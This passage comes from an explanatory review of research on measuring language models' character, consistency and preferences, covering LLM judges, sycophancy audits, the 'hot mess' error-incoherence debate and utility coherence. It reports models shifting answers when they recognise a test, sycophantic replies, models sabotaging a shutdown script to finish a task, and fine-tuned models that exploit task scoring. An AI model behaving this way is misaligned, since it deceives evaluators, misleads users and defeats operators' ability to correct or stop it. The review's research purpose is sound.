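A judge may mistake a model's writing style for a character trait. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring models' personality traits, mentions concerns about a verbose, emoji-heavy version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. If a judge treats emojis as a sign of warmth, a model that uses many emojis will score as warm even if it ignores what a distressed user has just said.

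Length can affect consistency scores directly. A one-sentence response can't contradict itself, so it gets a perfect internal consistency score. Shin and colleagues found that internal consistency correlated −.31 with the number of sentences and −.12 with the number of sentences the judge could rate. The first correlation means that length and internal consistency share about 10% of their variance. The researchers call both correlations very low, but 10% isn't negligible beside the 16% that internal consistency shares with the older accuracy score.

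Length doesn't seem to be the main influence on consistency, though. GPT-4o's posts averaged 24 sentences and its essays 15, yet the posts were slightly more consistent (.73 against .68). The texts were only 100 to 300 words long, so the study can't show what happens in a long conversation.

Researchers can test for the effect of style by rewriting every answer to a standard length and format, without emojis, and having the judge score it again. If the differences in warmth disappear, the first scores mostly reflected style. But people express warmth partly through their manner, so the rewriting may also remove some of the trait. Researchers should therefore decide before the test which features of style belong to the construct. For example, they might count exclamation marks as part of warmth, but probably not bullet points.

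### The judge's own preferences

Developers of judged benchmarks often check the judge against people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used an LLM judge to score 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for behaviour that could help or harm users. The judge agreed with the majority of expert raters in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was .667:

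kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two figures imply that chance would have produced agreement in about half of the cases, so the judge did much better than guessing. But they don't show whether its errors affected all models equally. The models' rates of desirable behaviour differed by at most 15.9 percentage points, and the judge disagreed with the experts in 16.7% of cases. If all the disagreements about one model favoured it, its score could rise by more than the gap between the best and worst models. This is unlikely, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could rule it out only by reporting, for each model, how often the judge agreed with the experts and the direction of its errors. The models' scores for avoiding harmful behaviour are less vulnerable to this problem because they differed by up to 38.6 points.

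A judge might favour models from its own developer, perhaps because their writing resembles its own. Researchers can test for this by having judges from different developers rate the same answers. In an invented example, developer A's judge gives an average warmth rating of 5.8 to A's models and 5.0 to B's models, while developer B's judge gives 5.2 to both. A judge that was merely generous would raise both ratings by the same amount, so the comparison to make is between the gaps:

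(5.8 − 5.0) − (5.2 − 5.2) = 0.8

The two judges' estimates of how much warmer A's models are differ by 0.8 points. A's judge could be scoring its own family too high, or B's judge could be scoring A's models too low. Human ratings of the same answers would help to decide which.

In a human check by Shin and colleagues, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences to which GPT-4o had given different ratings, and chose the sentence in each pair that showed more of the trait. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's ratings, with correlations of .67 to .76. But GPT-4o was also one of the 12 models in the study, and agreement across all the sentences doesn't show whether it rated its own sentences more generously.

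### Recognising a test

A questionnaire or staged conversation may contain cues that it is a test. Okada and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models detected that they were taking a Big Five test and shifted their answers towards more desirable profiles. A score from such a test would describe how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves with users.

To test this, researchers can keep a question's content the same and change only the cues. For instance, they might put a single questionnaire item into an ordinary request, or compare the model's behaviour in staged and real conversations. Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide their purpose, which is a weaker check because the new wording may also change what the items measure.

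Companies that run chatbots can avoid much of the problem by studying how people actually use them. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic audited such conversations for sycophancy. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality, and 25% of those about relationships.

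Test recognition is a less plausible rival here, but errors by the classifier remain one. If H is the share of sycophantic conversations that the classifier catches and F the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = H × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

If H is 90% and F is 5%, the reported 9% corresponds to a true rate of about 5%, and the reported 38% to about 39%. But F may differ by topic. The classifier could easily mistake a respectful answer about someone's faith for a failure to push back. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the acceptable conversations about spirituality, the true rate for that topic would be only about 13%. To compare topics, auditors need people to check a sample of conversations from each.

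Some topics may also give a model more opportunities to be sycophantic. A model can abandon its position under pressure only when the user pushes back, so the sycophancy rate could be higher for conversations about relationships simply because people argue more about them. Auditors could account for this by comparing only conversations in which the user challenged an answer.

A low sycophancy rate may also reflect a habit of disagreeing rather than good character. A model that contradicted everyone and never praised anything would do very well on three of the four criteria. To show that the score measures independent judgment, an audit would also have to measure needless disagreement and check that models with low sycophancy don't have more of it.

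### Separating model size from the trait

Larger models tend to do better on almost every test of ability, so scores on very different tests rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this distorts the results when researchers apply factor models, which psychologists developed for people, to AI benchmarks. The analysis tends to produce one dominant factor that looks like general ability but mostly reflects model size.

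Computer scientists started instead from scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, and replaced size with abilities estimated from benchmark scores. Their method treats the scores as if they contained no measurement error, so the estimated abilities fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches. In simplified form, with a and b as weights estimated from the data:

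ability = a × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

score = b × ability + error

In this model, size affects ability, and ability affects the scores. Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It did better than the ordinary factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted results on benchmarks outside the original set better than the adapted scaling laws did.

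Character scores can have the same problem. Suppose caution and warmth correlate .50 across models, and each correlates .60 with the logarithm of size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of .60 × .60, or .36, between two otherwise unrelated traits. A partial correlation estimates what remains among models of the same size:

(.50 − .36) / √((1 − .36) × (1 − .36)) = .22

Most of the apparent link between caution and warmth would come from comparing small models with large ones.

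Kearns's approach could work for character scores in principle, but size may not be the most important influence to model. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of 18 models, finds that the leading ones are becoming more alike in abstract and causal reasoning but differ widely in behaviours such as sycophancy. It attributes these differences to developers' training choices rather than size. The comparison can't prove this, because the models differ in many ways at once. Still, Meyer and colleagues also found only weak, nonsignificant correlations (−.14 to −.25) between response bias and the logarithm of size across 46 open models.

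Training choices are harder to control for than model size. No single number describes how a company trained its model to behave, and companies often don't publish the details. A researcher could include the developer as a separate variable, but would need several models from each developer to estimate its effect.

Removing the effect of size can also remove part of the trait. If larger models act more cautiously because they detect more risks, their extra caution is real, but a partial correlation discards it. Kearns's model instead keeps the effect of size as part of the ability. Applied to character, that structure would not treat all size-related caution as error, but it couldn't show whether size changed the models' caution or only their skill at answering the questionnaire. A separate test of how well each model understands the items would help. Comparing one model before and after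 training meant to make it more cautious would be more direct, because its size stays the same.

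## Coherence measured by repeating a question

Researchers can test a model's coherence without a personality questionnaire by asking it the same question in many separate conversations and measuring how much the answers vary. A model whose answers differ each time may be incoherent. Two teams published scores of this kind in 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions. One found that larger models are sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. The other found that leading models rarely contradict themselves and that larger models are more consistent by several ordinary measures.

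### The hot mess theory

The dispute goes back to the blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, in which the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about the dangers of AI involve a very capable system that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal. If the conjecture is right, advanced AI would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to carry out a long plan against people's interests.

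Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists. Four listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence (one person both listed and ranked entities). Among living things, among organisations and among AI models, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

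Different people did the two rankings, so no single rater's theory about intelligence and coherence could produce the correlation. But the survey is still weak evidence about coherence. The raters agreed far less about coherence than about intelligence. The instructions explained coherence in three ways: how well one fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how self-consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A large company might have dozens of goals and still rarely undermine itself, so a careful rater could place it high or low. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that the raters had read the question differently, and also raised the possibility that clever entities only look incoherent because people can't follow their reasons.

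### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the rankings with a calculation. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. For each question, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Their score adds up each quantity over a set of questions:

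error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are all inconsistent.

The score is easiest to understand on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to fix a fault in a program and automatic tests check the result. Suppose the agent's code passes one of these tests in a share p of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the average result is p. It follows that

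error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

For a single test, dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that passes in 29 of 30 runs scores .97, and one that never passes scores 0. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a second run would pass a test that the first run failed.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Besides SWE-bench, they used difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety, including some about the model itself being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there comes from sensitivity to context as well as random sampling. They separately trained small models to imitate a procedure that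 moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. This held across all the tasks and leading models when they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others but had much higher error-incoherence.

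That comparison shows that the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer in the runs where no answer stands out. Consistent with this, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget.

The findings on model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models didn't. In the experiment with small models, the larger ones made smaller errors overall, and variance accounted for a larger share of the remaining error.

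### How an accurate model gets the worst score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence can give the opposite result to what most people would expect. They invented four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' released code. For the same answers, the table adds entropy and error-incoherence calculated from squared distances, which Hägele and colleagues also used.

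| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Squared-distance version | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | .889 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | .125 | .111 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | .997 | .578 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | .940 | .500 | 1.10 |

Entropy measures how evenly the samples spread over the answers:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of samples that give each answer, and entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when all the answers match and 1.10 when they split evenly among three options. The models in the first two rows have the same entropy because each gives one answer eight times and another answer once. But the model that is nearly always right has the highest possible error-incoherence, while the model that is nearly always wrong has very low error-incoherence.

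This happens because the main version of the score averages the logarithm of each option's probability across samples. When a sample is a single letter, that option has a probability of 1 and the others have a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is negative infinity, so the software replaces 0 with 10⁻¹², whose logarithm is about −27.6. In the first row, the average logarithm is −27.6 × 1/9, or −3.1, for the correct answer and −27.6 × 8/9, or −24.5, for answer B. Converting these averages back into probabilities gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1. The model's average answer therefore counts as correct, the bias is practically zero, and the one wrong answer counts entirely as variance.

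Graham and colleagues show that, unless the top answers are nearly tied,

error-incoherence ≈ samples that depart from the model's most common answer / samples that miss the correct answer

In the second row, one sample departs from the most common answer and eight miss the correct one, which gives 1/8, or .125.

The same ratio explains how error-incoherence can rise as accuracy rises across a whole set of questions. Suppose a smaller and a larger model each answer 100 questions, repeating each question many times.

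| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 10 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 60 | 90 |
| Lapses on those questions | 20% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 48% | 81% |
| Samples that depart from its usual answer | 12% | 9% |
| Error-incoherence | 12/52 = .23 | 9/19 = .47 |

The larger model departs from its usual answer less often, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. Most of the smaller model's errors are on questions it always gets wrong, and the larger model has learned to answer many of those.

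Graham and colleagues checked whether this happens with real models. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, they calculated four other measures for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families: entropy, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample departs from the most common answer, and how often a model wrongly answers a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, and they fell on GPQA as well. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

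However, these measures also depend on accuracy. A model that always answers correctly also answers consistently, so knowledge alone could explain why larger models are more consistent. For a fairer test, researchers could look only at questions a model gets wrong twice, measure how often it picks the same wrong option, and compare large and small models on that rate.

The effect of accuracy is a poor explanation for the finding about reasoning length. Models were usually less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. In the comparison of runs on the same question, accuracy hardly differed. The finding about reasoning length is therefore better supported than the one about size.

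### A sound statistic with a misleading name

One could answer that the score fits its definition. If a model answers a question correctly eight times in nine, its one mistake is a lapse rather than a systematic error, so a score of 1.0 is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times, its errors are mostly systematic, and the score of .125 reflects that.

Sohl-Dickstein makes this defence in reply to a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The reply says that the score measures only the share of error due to variance, not how often the model errs or how consistent its successful runs are. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that a broken model with one fixed output would count as coherent. The definition dates back to the 2023 blog post, where a footnote stated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance.

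I find this defence convincing for the statistic. The share of errors that are lapses is useful to know because a developer can often fix a lapse by running the model again or combining several answers. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, whose variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged. The statistic has a minor fault, which is that a model that guesses at random scores .940 in the table, slightly below one that leans towards the correct answer. That score also depends on the tiny number in the software, and would be .76 if the number were 10⁻³.

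Even with this defence, the name is misleading, because "incoherent" suggests a model that contradicts itself a lot, and the score can be 1.0 for a model that hardly ever does. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". A comment posted on the authors' behalf below the critical forum post concedes that the original word caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The accompanying blog post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

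The revised paper also applies the new name too broadly. It reverses the survey's coherence rankings and presents them as rankings of error-incoherence, but nobody asked the raters about errors. An institution with conflicting goals might make few mistakes, and they might all be the same. The survey can't serve as convergent evidence for the score unless someone shows that both measure the same property.

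*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also questions that paper's conclusions about safety. It describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which almost never errs but has an error-incoherence close to 1. The critic asks why that score should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model's bad behaviour would at least be unlikely to form a consistent pattern across runs and over time.

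That reply is reasonable for errors like those in the experiments. But exam questions have known correct answers, and a model's mistakes on them give little information about what goals it would pursue elsewhere. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

### Why a coherent model might vary its answers

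Unlike error-incoherence, entropy can be measured without knowing the correct answer, but it would be far too high if different wordings counted as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) addressed this by introducing semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups.

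Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They computed semantic entropy from these groups to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy based on wording. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the method detects errors a model makes consistently. It can also divide answers too finely. When asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted the difference as uncertainty.

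Graham and colleagues give two reasons why a coherent model might still give answers that differ in meaning. One is that an ambiguous question may have several reasonable readings, and the model can choose a different one each time. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers later made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, most of the resistance disappeared.

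The other explanation is that the model is indifferent between the two options, so trivial cues may decide its answer when the question requires a choice. In one study that Graham and colleagues cite, GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once the researchers offered one.

Experiments confirm that how much a model's answers vary doesn't show why they vary. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers and one too vague to answer without clarification. They measured how well semantic entropy identified poor responses, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is ideal. It scored .589 on single-answer questions, .429 on questions with several valid answers, and .444 on a mix of vague and single-answer questions.

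Questions with several valid answers made models look uncertain when they weren't, while a vague question could make an uncertain model look confident because it settled on one reading.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that six such measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. One of their ambiguous questions is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, so a model that gives each half the time hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

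### Sorting answers into incompatible positions

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations by writing 175 short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. The questions cover ethics, advice, AI safety, the model's situation, its view of itself, and users' delusions. In one, a user who has had four beers asks the model to confirm that it's fine to drive home. The answers are open-ended, so a model can say it has no preference, and it counts as consistent if it says this every time.

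Each model answered each question 20 times. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into incompatible positions. Two answers are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely hold both. This test is looser than requiring answers to have the same meaning. For example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" would pass because both can be true. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across positions. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, the entropy is 0.20 nats.

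Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06 nats. A model would get that average if one of its 20 answers differed from the others on 30% of the questions and all 20 agreed on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Versions of GPT-4.1 that had undergone narrow fine-tuning, further training on one limited kind of example, did much worse. Researchers use such models to study misaligned behaviour. One version was trained to write insecure code, another to exploit the way tasks are scored, and others to give politically slanted answers about economics. Their average entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than the leading models'. When asked "Who are you?", the insecure-code model gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities.

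The repeated answers also cast doubt on a claim about character. Researchers had trained another version, Wolf, on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and reported that it adopted a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that Wolf was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself, which looks more like a habit of mentioning Hitler than a persona. A test that only counts how often a model calls itself Hitler would miss this because it doesn't include questions about anyone else.

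Lost ability may explain part of the incoherence. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the problems in a school mathematics test. The insecure-code version solved 78% and the version that exploits scoring solved 74%, and these two were also the most incoherent. A model that has trouble understanding questions may contradict itself for that reason alone. Graham and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes in these cases.

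Lost ability cannot fully explain the lower coherence, because Wolf solved 95% of the problems and was still less coherent than the leading models. When Graham and colleagues added written reasoning to the insecure-code training data, the resulting model solved 93%. Its entropy fell by 0.27 nats but remained well above that of the leading models. Mixing ordinary examples into the economics data restored coherence to the original model's level.

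Graham and colleagues also checked whether changes in framing affect consistency. They asked 20 factual questions in three ways, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

total spread = average spread within one framing + extra spread from combining the framings

The leading models scored below 0.08 nats in total. The two most incoherent versions scored 0.54 and 0.64, and most of their variation was between answers to the same framing. Their answers therefore varied mainly by chance rather than in response to the tip or the threat.

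### How far to trust the judge

Since the entropy depends on the judge's groups, Graham and colleagues tested the judge in four ways:

- They repeated the sorting three times with the answers in a different order. The judge agreed with itself 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several.
- A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also agreed with the original judge on 92% of the sets.
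- On 87 artificial sets with known groups, including some with one contradictory answer among 20, the judge made no mistakes.
- A program that groups texts by similarity, without a judge, also split 95% of the sets that the judge had split.

The first three are good evidence that the judge is steady and can find clear contradictions. The last is much weaker. The program found an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it probably also split most of the sets that the judge kept as one group. Unless we know how many of those sets it split, the 95% can't show that the two methods agree.

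None of the checks compares the judge's groups with those of human readers on real answers. Both judges are Claude models that were among the 16 models in the study, so they might share a tolerance for the kinds of inconsistency that Claude models produce. Asking people to sort a few hundred sets of answers, including some from each developer's models, would test this.

### What the choice of questions builds in

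Graham and colleagues say that their method has high specificity, meaning that it rarely labels a coherent model incoherent. Their main evidence is that the leading models score well, but this supports their claim only if those models are coherent, which is what the score is meant to measure. The judge's instructions also encourage low contradiction scores by describing a verdict of "no contradiction" as common and warning against inventing contradictions. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it may lead the judge to overlook subtle conflicts.

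The questions may favour the leading models. Developers train their models to discourage drunk driving, to describe themselves as AI systems and to accept human oversight. When a question has an "obviously desirable" answer, the model has often already been trained to give it. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the score towards models trained this way. Narrow fine-tuning may disturb these trained answers, so the large gap between the two groups could partly measure how well the original safety training has survived.

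A fairer set would include clear, important questions for which developers are unlikely to have trained a standard response, such as how a small charity should divide its emergency fund between two specific projects. Researchers would first have to check that people understand each question the same way, then give models an explicit option to say that either choice is fine. Graham and colleagues had no independent test of either condition and relied on their own judgment.

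The judge only compares a model's answers to the same question. Even with a perfect set of questions, it would miss contradictions between answers to different questions, such as the conflicting advice about a supplement in the earlier example.

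## Coherence measured by preferences

Preferences let researchers check a model's answers to different questions against each other. A model that prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a book should also prefer the holiday to the book. If it doesn't, its preferences contradict each other, even if it answers each question the same way every time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such preferences to argue that language models have coherent values and that more capable models have more coherent ones.

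### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and had them choose the preferred one by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and ran most prompts ten times.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a utility, or a number for how strongly the language model favours it. The utility varies from one comparison to the next, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of choosing x over y is

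P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 1.2 and the square root is 1.0, so the model should choose the fall in poverty in Φ(1.2), or 88%, of comparisons. Fitting means finding the values of μ and σ that best match all the observed choices.

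Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence for coherence was:

- Held-out prediction: the fitted utilities predicted choices between pairs that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and they did so better for more capable models.
- Transitivity: cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles.
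- Open questions: when asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that a single ranking, plus some noise, summarises a model's choices well enough to predict new ones. Random answers would fail this test, so passing it is evidence that the model isn't choosing at random. But we can learn little from the fit about what produces the ranking.

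Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite a philosophical objection that utility representations are easy to obtain. Representation theorems in decision theory state the conditions under which choices fit a utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these are "if and only if" conditions, so any choices that meet them have a utility function, whatever produced them. If a program always picked the option with more letters, its choices would contain no cycles and its "utilities" would predict held-out choices almost perfectly, but nobody would say it valued long words.

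Mazeika and colleagues can exclude such a crude rule, because GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the outcomes into six other languages, reworded the question or changed the option labels. They can less easily exclude the possibility that a model picks whichever outcome people would generally call better. More capable models know more about what people value, so this would explain why their choices are more consistent and why Mazeika and colleagues found that their utilities resemble each other more. It is a weaker explanation for rankings that most people would reject. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

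Held-out pairs also use the same kind of prompt as the pairs used for fitting, so predicting them accurately is closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's terms. Hung found that differences between models' preferences depended mostly on the question format, which suggests that sharing one kind of prompt can matter a lot.

### Adding a neutral option

Forced-choice questions have no option for indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries, using either a four-point scale that forced a preference or a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

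Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy came largely from how the researchers asked. Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because their method can detect some kinds of indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which is what an indifferent model should get. If GPT-4o were indifferent to nationality and showed it in the same way, the forced choices would have produced no hierarchy.

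They also expected a model to deny such preferences if asked directly, and it may have learned to reply "No preference" in training. Neither answer is obviously the sincere one. A weak association between a country and something pleasant could consistently sway a forced choice but have no effect when the model can decline to choose.

The ten-to-one exchange rate might seem too large for a weak association to explain, but the rate depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives as

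U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, the number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is exp((b(Japan) − b(US))/a). If b is 0.46 higher for Japan, this exchange rate is about 1.6 when a is 1 but about 10 when a is 0.2. The same small bias towards Japan can therefore look mild or shocking, depending on how strongly the model's preferences respond to the number of lives saved.

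Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure. A better test would keep the neutral option and offer unequal numbers, such as ten American lives against one Japanese life. A model that values all lives equally should choose the ten American lives.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers an apartment to a kayak, it should also prefer a nicer apartment to the kayak. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each to make a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained.

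Each model compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and comparison outcome. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give this example of a curve that passes:

.10, .20, .35, .50, .65, .75, .90

Changing the fifth value is enough to make it fail:

.10, .20, .35, .50, .48, .75, .90

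The second model chooses the improved outcome at step 5 slightly less often than the original at step 4, so its curve fails even though it rises everywhere else. Ajayi and colleagues use "strict monotonicity" to mean the share of curves that pass.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
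| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the rate in five of these six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5. The increases were large in the GPT-5.4 family and small elsewhere. The average rate across all 16 configurations in the study, including some models tested in only one mode, was 59.5%.

The failures don't seem to come from disagreement about which steps are better. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. A model may thus prefer step 5 to step 4, yet choose step 5 over a kayak less often than it chooses step 4 over a kayak. A test for cycles among a fixed set of outcomes can miss this kind of inconsistency.

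However, a model can fail a strict monotonicity test because of sampling noise alone. Suppose the passing curve above gives a model's true probabilities, and its 20 choices at each step are independent draws. The observed win rates would then rise without a dip only about 40% of the time, so a model with perfectly ordered preferences would usually fail.

The actual noise was probably much smaller. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so repeated answers should mostly match, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. But a model near a tie can still change an answer between runs, and one changed answer in 20 is enough to make a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues describe a check that resamples each curve 2,000 times and counts how often it passes, but their results tables don't include it. Without that check, 59.5% is best read as a lower estimate of how often the underlying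 preferences are in order.

The test is also too lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that rejects all seven versions of the apartment in favour of curing a disease has a win rate of 0 for every version. Those choices may be sensible, but they don't show that the model responds to the quality of the apartment. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a significant trend in 86.1% of its curves, though only 25.3% were strictly monotonic. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit could come from flatter curves. A fairer score would leave out flat curves and count only dips larger than noise would produce.

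### Preferred outcomes as rewards

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animals, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of .944, so the models' preferences were coherent in Mazeika and colleagues' sense.

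The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. Each task came in two versions, which both described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three LLM judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

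If preferred outcomes motivated the models, the high-ranked side should have won well over half of the comparisons. The table also shows three other contrasts, which Zhou and Ackerman used as controls.

| Contrast | Side counted | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without a plea for effort | With plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
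| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

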